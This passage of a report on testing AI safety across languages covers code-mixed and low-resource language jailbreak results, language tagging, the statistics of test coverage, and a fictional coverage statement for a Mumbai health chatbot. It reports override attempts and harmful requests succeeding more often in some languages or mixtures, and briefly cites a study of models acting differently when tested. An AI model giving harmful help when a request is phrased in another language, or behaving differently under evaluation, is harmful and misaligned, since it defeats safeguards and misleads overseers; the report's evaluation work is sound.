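The filter wrongly flagged more harmless texts in the mixture than in either language, so the premise failed for this kind of error. However, the Tamil figure is probably low because the filter sent nearly two thirds of the Tamil texts to a person, so it had fewer chances to flag one wrongly itself. The mixture falls between the two languages on the other two rows. A second filter, MetaHateBERT, did far worse, wrongly flagging 2.9% of harmless texts in English and 43.6% in the mixture. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues used software to write the mixed versions and discarded about a quarter of them as faulty, so real online posts may be messier.

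For chatbots, the best comparison is on speech. Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, put the same harmful requests to nine models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in every pair of these languages. The table shows how often the models gave harmful help, on average and for four of the models:

| Model | One language | English and another | Two others |
|---|---|---|---|
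| Average of nine | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| SALMoNN | 24.8% | 19.5% | 10.7% |

Mixing in English made hardly any difference on average, and three of the nine models did slightly or clearly better on those mixtures. Eight of the nine did worse on mixtures without English. Part of that difference isn't due to mixing, because the single-language column includes English, which was usually the safest language.

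Even so, the premise fails for Gemma 3n. Its 4.6% failure rate is an average over five languages, so if every failure had been in one language, say Italian, the rate in Italian would have been 23%. Italian is in half of the pairs without English, so the weaker language of each pair would have had an average rate of 11.5%. No other distribution of the failures gives a higher average, yet the mixtures had a rate of 14.2%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives at most 6.8%, against 7.9% for the mixtures, though that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

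Poor understanding doesn't explain the increase, because the models also became less useful. They carried out 70.9% of harmless spoken requests in one language and 55.7% in mixtures without English. SALMoNN is the exception, but its apparent improvement is probably another case of incidental non-assistance. Its rate of harmful help was low, but it also carried out only 12.7% of the harmless requests in those mixtures.

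All the speech was synthetic and used one voice. The automatic judge was least reliable on mixtures without English, where it agreed with people 76.7% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a reply was harmful or merely off topic. Refusal rates don't depend on that distinction, and they fell from 81.5% for speech in one language to 69.8% for mixtures without English.

Other evidence fits the premise better. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, asked three small models questions about passages in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two with Hindi as the main language. Answers were faithful to the passage about as often in the mixture as in Hindi. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were faithful 86.4% of the time in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in the mixture. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 81.5%, 3.3% and 5.9%.

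The scoring counts words shared with a reference answer, which may partly explain why those Hindi rates are so low. The comparison between Hindi and the mixture is still fair, since both used the same questions and scoring. Singh also trained simple classifiers to detect unfaithful answers from a model's internal activity. For all three models, classifiers trained on Hindi worked better on the mixture than those trained on English. The main language may therefore be a better guide to a mixture than the language with more safety evidence, which is usually English. But Singh used software to make the mixed text from the Hindi text, so the two were bound to be similar.

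### Comparisons with English alone

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, report much larger effects. They compared harmful requests in English with the same requests in mixtures of English and ten other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and German:

| Model | English | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% |
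| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 72.1% |

These average rates of harmful replies are good evidence that, for these three small models, results in English don't carry over to mixtures. But Banerjee and colleagues didn't test the other ten languages alone, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from mixing and how much from the other language. For example, phi-4B gave harmful replies to 74% of the requests in mixed Hindi and English, but if it would have done the same in plain Hindi, the mixing added nothing.

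The exact rates also depend heavily on the requests and the judge. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to more than a quarter of Banerjee and colleagues' English requests, but to none of the 75 English requests that Gaikwad counted for it.

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) tested requests in English and other single languages as well as in a mixture. GPT-4o's replies were unsafe 13.7% of the time in English, 18.1% in Chinese, 19.4% in Korean, 21.0% in Javanese and 26.0% in the mixture. Claude 3 Sonnet's rate was highest in Korean, at 13.4%, and only 3.2% in the mixture. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained it on the original English requests. Each mixed request combined about eight languages, which people don't do when they write. The study is therefore a stress test and can't support a claim that a model is safe or unsafe when Hindi is mixed with English.

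None of the chatbots in these studies is current, and safety training in more languages has probably lowered the rates of unsafe replies. Gaikwad measured 9.3% across five languages other than English, while an earlier team, using different requests, measured 79% on GPT-4 in 2023. The finding that still applies is that results for mixed-language input vary. It was sometimes less safe than either language alone, sometimes about as safe as the weaker one and sometimes safer, so a developer can't assume any of these outcomes for a new model.

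### Labels for mixed text

When a file contains several varieties of one language, ISO's framework recommends linking each part of the file to its own variety where possible, for example by speaker or time span. This applies to a chat that moves between Egyptian and Saidi only if the author treats both as varieties of Arabic. It does not apply to a mix of Hindi and English, which are separate languages under any classification. The closest option in the framework for that case is a note of influence, as in "Urdu spoken in London (with influence from English)".

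The same method would work when two languages alternate between turns or sentences, because each turn or sentence is in one language. If the languages mix within a sentence, the author would have to label the language of every word. A word that combines both languages may not be divisible into single-language parts.

Unicode's tags instead give the mixture a single label. The main language comes first, so "hi-t-en-h0-hybrid" means Hindi with English mixed in, and "en-t-hi-h0-hybrid" means English with Hindi mixed in. If the Hindi is in Latin letters, the tag includes the script as usual, as in "hi-Latn-t-en-h0-hybrid".

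The last two parts of the tag are essential because, in the T extension, "hi-t-en" alone means Hindi translated from English. Software that drops them mislabels a mixture as a translation. The hybrid tag also fills the position where a translation's source language would go. In *Interpreting t-h0- mechanism* (2019), another mailing-list discussion, a contributor who tagged Eonaviego, a variety from northern Spain, as a hybrid of Asturian and Galician had no valid way to tag a translation to or from it. A developer whose mixed prompts are translations from English has the same problem and should mention the translation in words.

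Davis (2017), also in *Spanglish*, proposed an early form of these tags after requests for a way to select content in "deep" mixtures such as Hinglish. Shawn, another participant, asked whether such a mixture has consistent enough grammar and vocabulary to be useful to a community, and how a tag would separate communities that mix the same languages differently. This objection matters for a safety claim because students in Delhi and shopkeepers in London would get the same tag, though they may mix Hindi and English in different proportions and with different words. The tag is still better than the word "Hinglish", which is ambiguous.

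### What to name in the claim

Since the tag leaves out so much, a claim about mixed input should also describe the mixture in words. It should name the pair of languages, the main language, the script, the level of mixing, and whether the tests included switches between turns. A description might look like this:

- **Pair and main language:** Hindi mixed with English, with Hindi as the main language (hi-Latn-t-en-h0-hybrid).
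- **Script:** Latin letters, informal spelling.
- **Level:** Within sentences. The average Code-Mixing Index is 28, by Das and Gambäck's formula, and the language changes at 35% of word boundaries.
- **Borrowing:** English words in a named Hindi dictionary count as Hindi.
- **Switches between turns:** Not tested.

If the prompts also include English sentences with Hindi words in them, the author should report those results separately, because the main language can change the score.

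Language switches between turns need their own line because tests on single messages can't include them, and all the studies of mixing described above used single messages or texts. A suitable test would check whether the model still uses information from before the switch. For example, a user might mention in Hindi that he is 14, chat about school for a while, and then ask in English how much vodka he can safely drink. A model that would have taken his age into account in an all-Hindi conversation should do so here too.

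## How finely to divide coverage and how much evidence each part needs

A cell is one combination of language, dialect, script, register and mixing for which a developer reports evidence separately. Twelve languages with three dialects, two scripts and two registers each make 12 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 cells, before any mixing. The same 12 languages form 66 pairs that people might mix, or 132 mixtures if either language in a pair can supply the grammar. Reporting results separately for five kinds of harm would require 720 sets of prompts for the unmixed cells alone. Hardly any developers will write that many, so they have to choose which differences deserve their own cell and how many prompts each cell gets.

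### What an average hides

Treating all coverage as a single cell requires the least testing. Suppose a developer tests ten language varieties with 500 prompts each, and the model fails on 1% of the prompts in nine varieties and 20% in the tenth. The total is 45 + 100 = 145 failures in 5,000 prompts, an average failure rate of 2.9%. That rate is nearly three times too high for the first nine varieties and about seven times too low for the tenth.

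Weighting the average by use can hide the problem even more. If only 1% of users write the tenth variety, the weighted failure rate is 1.19%. That rate is a fair estimate of how often the whole service fails, but someone who wants harmful help can choose to write in the tenth variety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises against a single aggregate score. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by type of harm.

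Reporting only the worst cell can mislead, because the worst of many results is partly bad luck. If a model's true failure rate is 1% in each of 40 cells, and each cell is tested with 100 prompts, there is about an even chance that at least one cell will show four or more failures. A developer should retest a variety with new prompts before concluding that the model is less safe in it.

### How many clean prompts a claim needs

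Say that a model fails on a fraction p of all requests of some kind. It passes one randomly chosen request with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without failures is very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the largest p still allowed is the one for which

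(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n independent prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. So 300 prompts without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, while 100 support only 3% and 30 only 10%.

A clean run is a lot to ask, even of a good model. If a model's true failure rate were 0.47%, the rate that Anthropic reported for Claude.ai in its seven-language test, only about one run of 300 in four would be clean. A developer can still claim "less than 1%" after a failure or two, but it needs more prompts:

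| Failures found | Prompts needed in one cell | Prompts needed in each of 40 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 670 |
| 1 | 470 | 900 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,100 |

The developer has to fix the number of prompts in advance. If it keeps adding prompts until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The last column is for developers that make 40 claims at once. A 95% bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so making 40 claims raises the chance that at least one is wrong. If the model's true failure rate were exactly 1% in all 40 cells, there would be an 87% chance that at least one cell showed no failures in 300 prompts, and the developer would wrongly list it as "below 1%". A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of cells. Each cell then gets 0.125%, the logarithm becomes −6.7 instead of −3, and each cell needs about 670 prompts without a failure. The whole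 test grows from 12,000 prompts to about 27,000.

The correction grows slowly. With 144 cells, each cell needs a clean run of about 800 prompts, so most of the extra prompts come from having more cells to fill. A developer can skip the correction if it commits beforehand to claiming nothing unless all 40 cells come out clean. A false claim then requires the bad cell to pass by luck, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Few developers would accept those terms, since a single failure in 12,000 prompts would leave them with no claim.

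### Why translated copies are not new evidence

The rule of three requires independent prompts, and translations of the same prompt are not independent. If a developer writes 300 English prompts, translates them into 11 other languages and gets 3,600 clean results, those results don't support a claimed failure rate below 0.1% (3/3,600), because the test contains only 300 distinct requests. If none of them asks for a forged prescription, the test omits forged prescriptions in all 12 languages.

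The loss depends on how often the copies of a prompt succeed or fail together. If they always did, the 3,600 results would count as only 300 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between copies, they would count as about 550 for estimating the average. The developer can still treat each language as a separate cell with 300 prompts, but every cell will share any gap in the original set. Paraphrases of one prompt and repeated runs of it have the same weakness.

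An advantage of translated sets is that the requests are the same, so a difference in results between two languages can't come from one set being harder. This holds only if the translations are accurate, and often they aren't. In the multilingual exercise by government AI institutes that Vij and colleagues describe, the word "forge", in a request about handwriting, became a Malay word that just means "copy". Another prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese reviewer applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired. The Frontier Model Forum adds that many multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English-language ones, which models may have seen in training.

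### The joint testing exercise

That exercise is still one of the most detailed public comparisons of safety across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran it until early 2025. Its members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to override a model's instructions, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Some languages had fewer prompts, including Cantonese, which had 148. Another model judged every reply, and people who knew the language then checked whether the reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

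The published results call the models A and B without saying which is which. On average, 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Languages other than English were generally a little worse, but all stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. The table gives the main findings for each language, and how often the judge disagreed with people:

| Language | Finding | Disagreement |
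|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Override attempts succeeded 63.7% of the time on one model, against 26.3% in English | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Inconsistent safety, and over 75% of one model's replies were in English | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 65% and 67% of replies to override attempts were acceptable | 10.6% |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 comparisons, only the English reply was acceptable | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point from English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on override attempts | 8.3% |
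| Korean | 98 override attempts worked only in Korean and 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | The two models differed by up to 31 points | 5% or less |
| Malay | Generally weaker than English | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | No clear gap from English, but few replies were fully in Cantonese | 5% or less |
| English | Privacy scores were 8 and 14 points below the best other language | 5% or less |

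With 699 prompts, chance can move a score of 85% by nearly three points either way, so the overall French gap could be due to chance, but the Japanese gap is far too large for that. Averaging over the five kinds of harm would have hidden most of the Japanese gap, as would averaging over languages. The sets of 100 prompts are also so small that even a perfect score on one would show only that the failure rate was below about 3%.

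The human reviewers' disagreements with the judge matter as much as the scores. In its first summary of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the network reported that the automated results had looked fairly similar across languages until human reviewers checked them. In the most common disagreement, the judge had accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. In Farsi, where a polite refusal may come late in a reply, the judge missed refusals unless they were at the start. The 8.3% disagreement in French is less worrying than the figure suggests, because most of it was about whether a reply counted as a refusal, and the reviewers agreed with the judge 97% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

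A judge that misses failures raises the upper bound given by the rule of three, as the Japanese results show. On 400 prompts, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable replies from one model, of which the judge caught 41, and 30 from the other, of which it caught 11. If a judge catches a share s of failures and flags none in n replies, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(s × n). With 300 replies and a judge that catches 11 in 30 failures, the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.7%. Even that is optimistic, because 30 unacceptable replies are too few to estimate precisely what share the judge misses. The Japanese reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

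*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's next exercise, which tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Reviewers no longer saw the judges' verdicts on their main sheet. Two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages, with Hindi replacing Cantonese and Malay. Pass rates varied by language from about 33% to 57% for the first agent, which did best in English, and from 14% to 35% for the second, which did not.

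These rates are much lower than those in the earlier exercise, but the two sets don't measure quite the same thing. An agent could fail a harmless task by handling its tools badly, and such failures made up about 30% of English results on these tasks. One judge model's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and another's on 23–41%, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the reviewers. Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps, since two percentage points are only about three tasks. Chance alone could shift a typical result in the first agent's range by about eight points either way.

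The network's July 2026 guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It also points out that the number of test items limits what a test can detect. The guide doesn't cover refusal tests, so it doesn't settle how many prompts each language needs.

### Ways to test fewer cells

Merging two cells assumes that they behave alike. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence for this, because a small test would miss most differences. Showing that two cells with failure rates of about 1% differ by less than one percentage point takes more than 500 prompts in each, even if the two results are identical. With that many prompts, the developer could have reported the cells separately. Merging can reduce testing later if the developer can test the next version of the model with one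 smaller set, but this assumes that the new version also treats the two cells alike. That may not hold, because models can differ in how they handle the same dialects. Arabic dialects made no difference on average for ALLaM 2, but the same dialects made a large difference for Qwen 3.8.

A hierarchical statistical model is a more gradual form of merging. It estimates each cell's failure rate from that cell's results and those of the other cells, relying more on the others when the cell has few prompts. It assumes that, before the test, there was no reason to expect this cell to be worse than the rest. In the example of the ten varieties, suppose the developer could test only 20 prompts in the tenth, and the AI model failed 4 of them. If the statistical model gives the 1% rate of the other nine the weight of 100 prompts, its estimate for the tenth is (1 + 4) ÷ (100 + 20), or 4.2%, while the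 true rate is 20%. The method works well when cells vary a little around a common rate, but it can hide a cell with a much higher rate, which is the one the developer most needs to find. If the tenth variety is the only one with little training data, the assumption is wrong, because there was a reason to expect more failures in that variety.

Programs often have too many settings to test every combination, so software testers use a different shortcut called pairwise testing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, defines it as testing in which every possible pair of values appears in at least one test. For example, a developer could test casual Hindi in Latin letters and formal Hindi in Devanagari, and skip the other two combinations. Each script and each register would still be tested in Hindi.

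With 36 separate dialects, each in two scripts and two registers, covering every pair takes 72 combinations, half of the 144 cells. Numbering the dialects 1 to 3 in every language would reduce this to 36, but that count is wrong because "dialect 2" of Hindi has nothing to do with "dialect 2" of Arabic. Some of the 72 combinations may not exist in real writing. A free tool from NIST, the US standards agency, can leave out impossible combinations, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by NIST researchers, presents a way to measure the share of combinations that an existing test set covers. A developer could add that figure to a comparison of its tests with the declared domain, like the one ISO requires for vehicles.

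Pairwise testing assumes that failures come from one value or from two together. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in a web server, a single value caused roughly 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer caused almost 90%. So pairwise tests could have missed about three failures in ten. Nobody has shown that language models follow the same pattern, and a failure could plausibly need a dialect, informal Latin spelling and slang together. A software fault also usually appears every time its triggering values are entered, so one test per pair may be enough. A language model fails on only some of the requests in a combination, so each of the 72 combinations still needs its 300 prompts. Pairwise testing is a good way to look for failures, but it can't put an upper bound on the failure rate in an untested combination.

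The last option is to use more prompts where they matter most. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers: full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others, and a safety floor for languages with little data. A developer that weights languages by use assumes that it knows who its users are and that they won't change, while one that weights by severity assumes that it can predict where a failure would do most harm. For deliberate misuse, the forum recommends covering more languages.

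### Does safety training carry over between languages?

All these methods would matter less if a model that learned to refuse in English then refused in every language, since a developer could test English thoroughly and extend the result. That idea is reasonable because models seem to represent much of a text's meaning in a form that languages share.

Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the internal signal that accompanies a refusal across 14 languages and found that it was much the same in every language where the model was already safe. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, objects that only one of the 14, Yoruba, was clearly short of data, and that it was also the exception to this pattern. She added three more languages and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba,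 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Belarusian shared the English refusal signal, but Bashkir and Tajik mostly did not. Ivanova concludes that the signal transfers between languages to varying degrees.

The rates for Bashkir and Tajik probably overstate the harm, because they include every reply that wasn't a refusal, even any that were useless. In Belarusian, only about 16% of replies counted as successful harmful answers. The model is also old. Still, Tajik and Farsi speakers can understand each other, so a developer might well have assumed that Tajik needed no separate test.

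Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal signal remained when small models read harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% remained in every case except Swahili on a Llama model, where about 27% did. On a Mistral model, Swahili prompts shifted activity slightly in the opposite direction. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to local culture gave similar results to literal translations, so the language itself seems to have been the main obstacle. Oppong and colleagues measured the models' internal activity, not their replies, so the results don't show how often the models would have answered.

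Training experiments are the most direct test. The researchers behind *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* took two Llama models without working safeguards and gave them safety training either in English alone or in 12 European languages. The table shows how often the trained models then gave harmful replies:

| Language tested | 8B, English only | 8B, all 12 | 70B, English only | 70B, all 12 |
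|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| German | 1.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Latvian | 6.2% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Slovak | 3.6% | 9.2% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 2.1% | 1.8% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Average of 12 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

For the smaller model, training in English worked slightly better than training in all 12 languages and used a twelfth as many examples. That is strong evidence for transfer, since the model had failed on 59% of the prompts before training. For the larger model, the same English training left big gaps in Slovak and Slovenian, although its English result was nearly perfect. All 12 languages use the Latin alphabet, so the experiment can't show how well English training would transfer to Hindi or Amharic.

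*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports a similar split. After safety training only in languages with plenty of data, Gemma-2-9B gave unsafe answers 1.16% of the time on one multilingual test. Qwen3-8B, trained the same way, gave them 5.88% of the time on that test and 23.39% on another.

Transfer therefore does happen, but it depends on the model, the language and the test. A developer can't assume it, but can check for it by testing languages that the safety training left out. The strength of this check depends mainly on how many languages are tested. If a developer picks ten untrained languages at random and finds all ten safe, the 95% upper bound on the share of other untrained languages that are unsafe is still about a quarter, however many prompts were used in each. Picking the ten languages with the easiest translators to find would support even less, because those languages probably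 also have the most training data.

### When to split a cell and when to merge

A developer should split a cell if one part of it differs from the rest by more than chance would explain, if a mistake in that part would have serious consequences, or if that part is likely to have many users. These are the same conditions used for naming a dialect separately, and they also apply to scripts, registers and mixtures. The developer should also split off any part that it hasn't tested.

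A developer can merge cells if it has tested every part on the current model and the published limit holds for the worst part. Suppose it tests Hindi with 300 prompts in each script and finds no failures in Devanagari and two in Latin script. The upper bounds on the failure rate are 1% and 2.1%, so the merged claim should be that the rate is below 2.1% for Hindi in either script. Pooling the results would give two failures in 600 prompts and a bound of about 1%, which the Latin-script results don't support.

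The two cells should stay separate if a buyer would act differently on their results, for instance by sending messages in Latin letters to a human, even though the merged claim is true. The number of cells also depends on how many prompts are available. With 12,000 prompts, a developer can test 40 cells if each claim of "below 1%" is to hold on its own. If it wants all the claims to hold jointly, it can test only 20, because each cell then needs a clean run of about 600 prompts. If it spread the prompts over 120 cells, a clean result in each would support only a claim of "below 3%".

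## Writing a coverage statement

A coverage statement is a document or table that sets out a coverage claim and the evidence for each part of it. Suppose Mumbai's health department runs an assistant on WhatsApp. People describe their symptoms, and the assistant tells them to get urgent care, gives them routine advice, or marks the conversation as unclear and passes it to a nurse. The department wants to claim that the assistant rarely misses an emergency. The assistant, the tests and all their figures are fictional.

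### The fields

Each row of the statement describes one cell. These are the fields, filled in for Hindi typed in Latin letters:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Language tag | hi-Latn |
| Dialect | Standard Hindi and Mumbai Hindi |
| Script and spelling | Latin letters, informal spelling |
| Register | Casual |
| Mixing | None |
| Input or output | Input, with replies in the same language and script |
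| Origin of the test text | Real messages to the city's helpline |
| Number of prompts | 500 |
| Failures | 4 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 1.8% |
| Model version and date | Version 2.3, October 2026 |
| Status | Included |

Readers can't interpret the number of failures unless they know what counts as a failure and who decided. Here, two doctors read every test conversation, and a failure is an emergency that the assistant treated as routine. The department should also report how often the doctors agreed in each language. When Khullar and colleagues checked the labels on their maternal health messages, two annotators agreed on all 17 Hindi messages in Devanagari but on only 13 of 17 Marathi ones. Those samples are tiny, but if the doctors disagreed that often, their disagreement would matter more than the difference between two failures and four.

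A coverage statement can describe where its text came from using terms from McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024). Found text is what people wrote for their own purposes, elicited text is what they wrote because a researcher asked them to, and synthetic text comes from a program. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which studies whether models act differently when they are tested in Indian languages, used Claude Opus to translate its prompts into Hindi and four other languages. The entry for those prompts would be "synthetic, translated by Claude Opus", so readers would know that the wording did not come from speakers of those languages.

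The status can be "included", "excluded" or "untested". "Excluded" means that the department tested the variety and decided not to make the claim for it, while "untested" means that the department has no evidence about the variety.

### The full table

Some information applies to every row, so the department can give it once:

- **System:** Version 2.3 of the assistant, tested in October 2026.
- **Replies:** In the user's language and script. The doctors counted any other reply as a failure.
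- **Codes:** ISO 639 as of October 2026.
- **Borrowing:** An English word counts as Hindi or Marathi if it is on the department's published word list.
- **Default:** The claim covers only the rows marked "included".

| Row | Tag | Dialect, register and mixing | Origin of test text | Prompts | Failures | Upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hi-Deva | Standard and Mumbai Hindi, casual, unmixed | Elicited from 60 speakers | 600 | 1 | 0.8% | Included |
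| 2 | hi-Latn | As row 1, informal spelling | Found, helpline messages | 500 | 4 | 1.8% | Included, with a condition |
| 3 | hi-Latn-t-en-h0-hybrid | As row 2, with English words within sentences | Found, helpline messages | 500 | 6 | 2.4% | Included, with a condition |
| 4 | mr-Deva | Standard and Mumbai Marathi, casual, unmixed | Elicited from 40 speakers | 400 | 2 | 1.6% | Included |
| 5 | mr-Latn | As row 4, regular spelling | Synthetic, converted from 300 prompts in row 4 | 300 | 15 | 7.6% | Excluded |
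| 6 | en-IN | Indian English | None | 0 | None | None | Untested |

The 95% confidence applies to each row's upper bound separately. Real results would probably be worse, since even the best models in Khullar and colleagues' study treated many emergencies as routine.

Marathi gets its own rows because Hindi results are a poor guide to other Indian languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the rate of safe replies varied by more than 17% across the 12 languages they studied. Marathi in Latin letters needs a separate row because many people write it that way. In Khullar and colleagues' sample, 165 of the 418 Marathi messages were in Latin letters. If the department had written only "Marathi", the inclusion rule would have extended the claim to messages in Latin letters.

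The evidence in row 5 is weak because software generated the spellings. It is enough to exclude romanized Marathi from the coverage statement for now, since the same 300 prompts caused at most two failures in Devanagari, but including it would require stronger evidence.

A published benchmark can't easily fill a row. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tests models on romanized instructions that mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, the kind of text in row 3. But its seven tasks include mathematics, word analogies and detecting toxic text, and none resembles spotting a medical emergency.

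Row 6 is needed because the company that made the underlying model didn't test this assistant, with the department's instructions and its definition of an emergency. The company surely tested the model itself in English. An "untested" row is most useful where readers would otherwise assume that somebody had done the testing.

### The same claim in sentences

The department can put a short summary above the table:

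> Version 2.3 of the assistant covers Hindi in Devanagari or Latin letters, Hindi mixed with English in Latin letters, and Marathi in Devanagari. In tests in October 2026, the upper bound on missed emergencies was between 0.8% and 2.4%, depending on the variety. For Latin letters, the claim holds only while a nurse reads every conversation that the assistant marks as unclear. The claim excludes Marathi in Latin letters, because the assistant missed 5% of emergencies in that variety. It also excludes everything else, including English, which nobody has tested. The assistant passes conversations outside the claim to a nurse.

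The condition about nurses greatly affects the results. In rows 2 and 3, the assistant marked 90 of the 1,000 emergencies as unclear, and the doctors counted these as successes because a nurse would read them. If the department cut its night shift and nobody read them until morning, failures would rise from 10 to 100, or 10% of the emergencies.

The default is restrictive because wrongly including a variety can do much more harm than wrongly leaving one out. If the department leaves out a variety that the assistant handles well, a nurse spends a few minutes on a conversation the assistant could have handled. If it includes a variety that the assistant handles badly, somebody with an emergency may get routine advice. A permissive definition would also cover Konkani and Tamil unless somebody remembered to exclude them.

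### Five hard inputs

Before publishing the statement, the department should check whether other people read it as intended. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend a mock interview, in which someone from outside the project treats each part of the document as a question. For a coverage statement, the outsider can bring messages that are hard to classify and try to work out which ones the claim covers.

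| Input | Covered? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Romanized Hindi: "Mere pet me bahut dard hai aur khoon aa raha hai" (My stomach hurts a lot and I'm bleeding) | Yes, while nurses read unclear conversations | Row 2 and its condition |
| Marathi in Devanagari: "माझ्या बाळाला श्वास घ्यायला त्रास होतोय" (My baby is having trouble breathing) | Yes | Row 4 |
| Bhojpuri: "हमरा लइका के बोखार बा" (My son has a fever) | No | The line on codes, then the default |
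| Hindi with one English word: "Bacche ko fever hai" (The child has a fever) | Yes, under the same condition as row 2 | The line on borrowing, then row 3 |
| A conversation that starts in Marathi and continues in Hindi | Unclear | Nothing |

Bhojpuri is a language of eastern India that many people in Mumbai speak at home. ISO 639 gives it its own code, "bho", so a claim about "hi" doesn't include it. But India's census counts Bhojpuri under Hindi, and some speakers would call their language Hindi. If the statement didn't name its code list, a reader relying on the census could reasonably conclude that row 1 covered the message about the boy with a fever.

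Which row the sentence with "fever" belongs in depends on the word list. Suppose the list includes "doctor" and "report" but not "fever", because Hindi speakers have the ordinary word "bukhaar". The sentence is then mixed and belongs in row 3. With "doctor" in place of "fever", it would belong in row 2. If the sentence with "fever" is written in Devanagari, it falls outside the claim, because row 1 covers only unmixed Hindi and no row covers mixed Hindi in that script. The department would have to test mixed Hindi in Devanagari to avoid sending this message to a nurse, even though it seems too simple to need one.

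The draft doesn't make clear whether the claim covers the last input. Suppose a woman writes in Marathi, in Devanagari, that she is eight months pregnant, and asks about diet. Ten minutes later she types in romanized Hindi that she has a bad headache and blurred vision. Together, the messages suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the second alone might look like a migraine. One reader could say that the claim covers the conversation because each message fits an included row. Another could object that every test conversation stayed in one row, so nobody knows whether the assistant would connect the two messages.

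The department can repair it by adding two sentences:

> Each row covers whole conversations. The claim excludes conversations that change language or script. Row 3 includes conversations in which only some of the Hindi messages contain English words.

Without the second sentence, a user who wrote "bukhaar" in one message and "fever" in the next would no longer fall under row 2 but would not clearly fall under row 3 either. Adding the sentence will send the nurses many more conversations, because people in Mumbai switch languages all the time. Testing conversations that switch between Marathi and Hindi would therefore be a sensible next step.

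### Data statements and model cards

Much of this format comes from two earlier proposals. The first, *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018), asks researchers to describe the language in any dataset they use. It asks for a BCP 47 tag and a description in words, such as "en-US" with "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California", as well as details of the speakers, the people who labelled the data, and the situation in which the speakers produced the text. Surveys of two conferences had found that between 33% and 81% of papers didn't name the language they studied.

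Bender and Friedman illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case. An American hospital builds a tool that monitors Twitter for signs of infectious disease, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The tool works badly there, and doctors order unnecessary tests. The developers discover that its language identifier had been trained only on edited American and British English, so it discarded most tweets from Abuja as "not English".

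The Mumbai assistant could fail in the opposite way. It relies on software to recognise conversations outside the claim, and if that software mistakes Bhojpuri for Hindi, the assistant will answer instead of calling a nurse. The department should therefore also test this software and report how often it fails to flag each excluded or untested variety.

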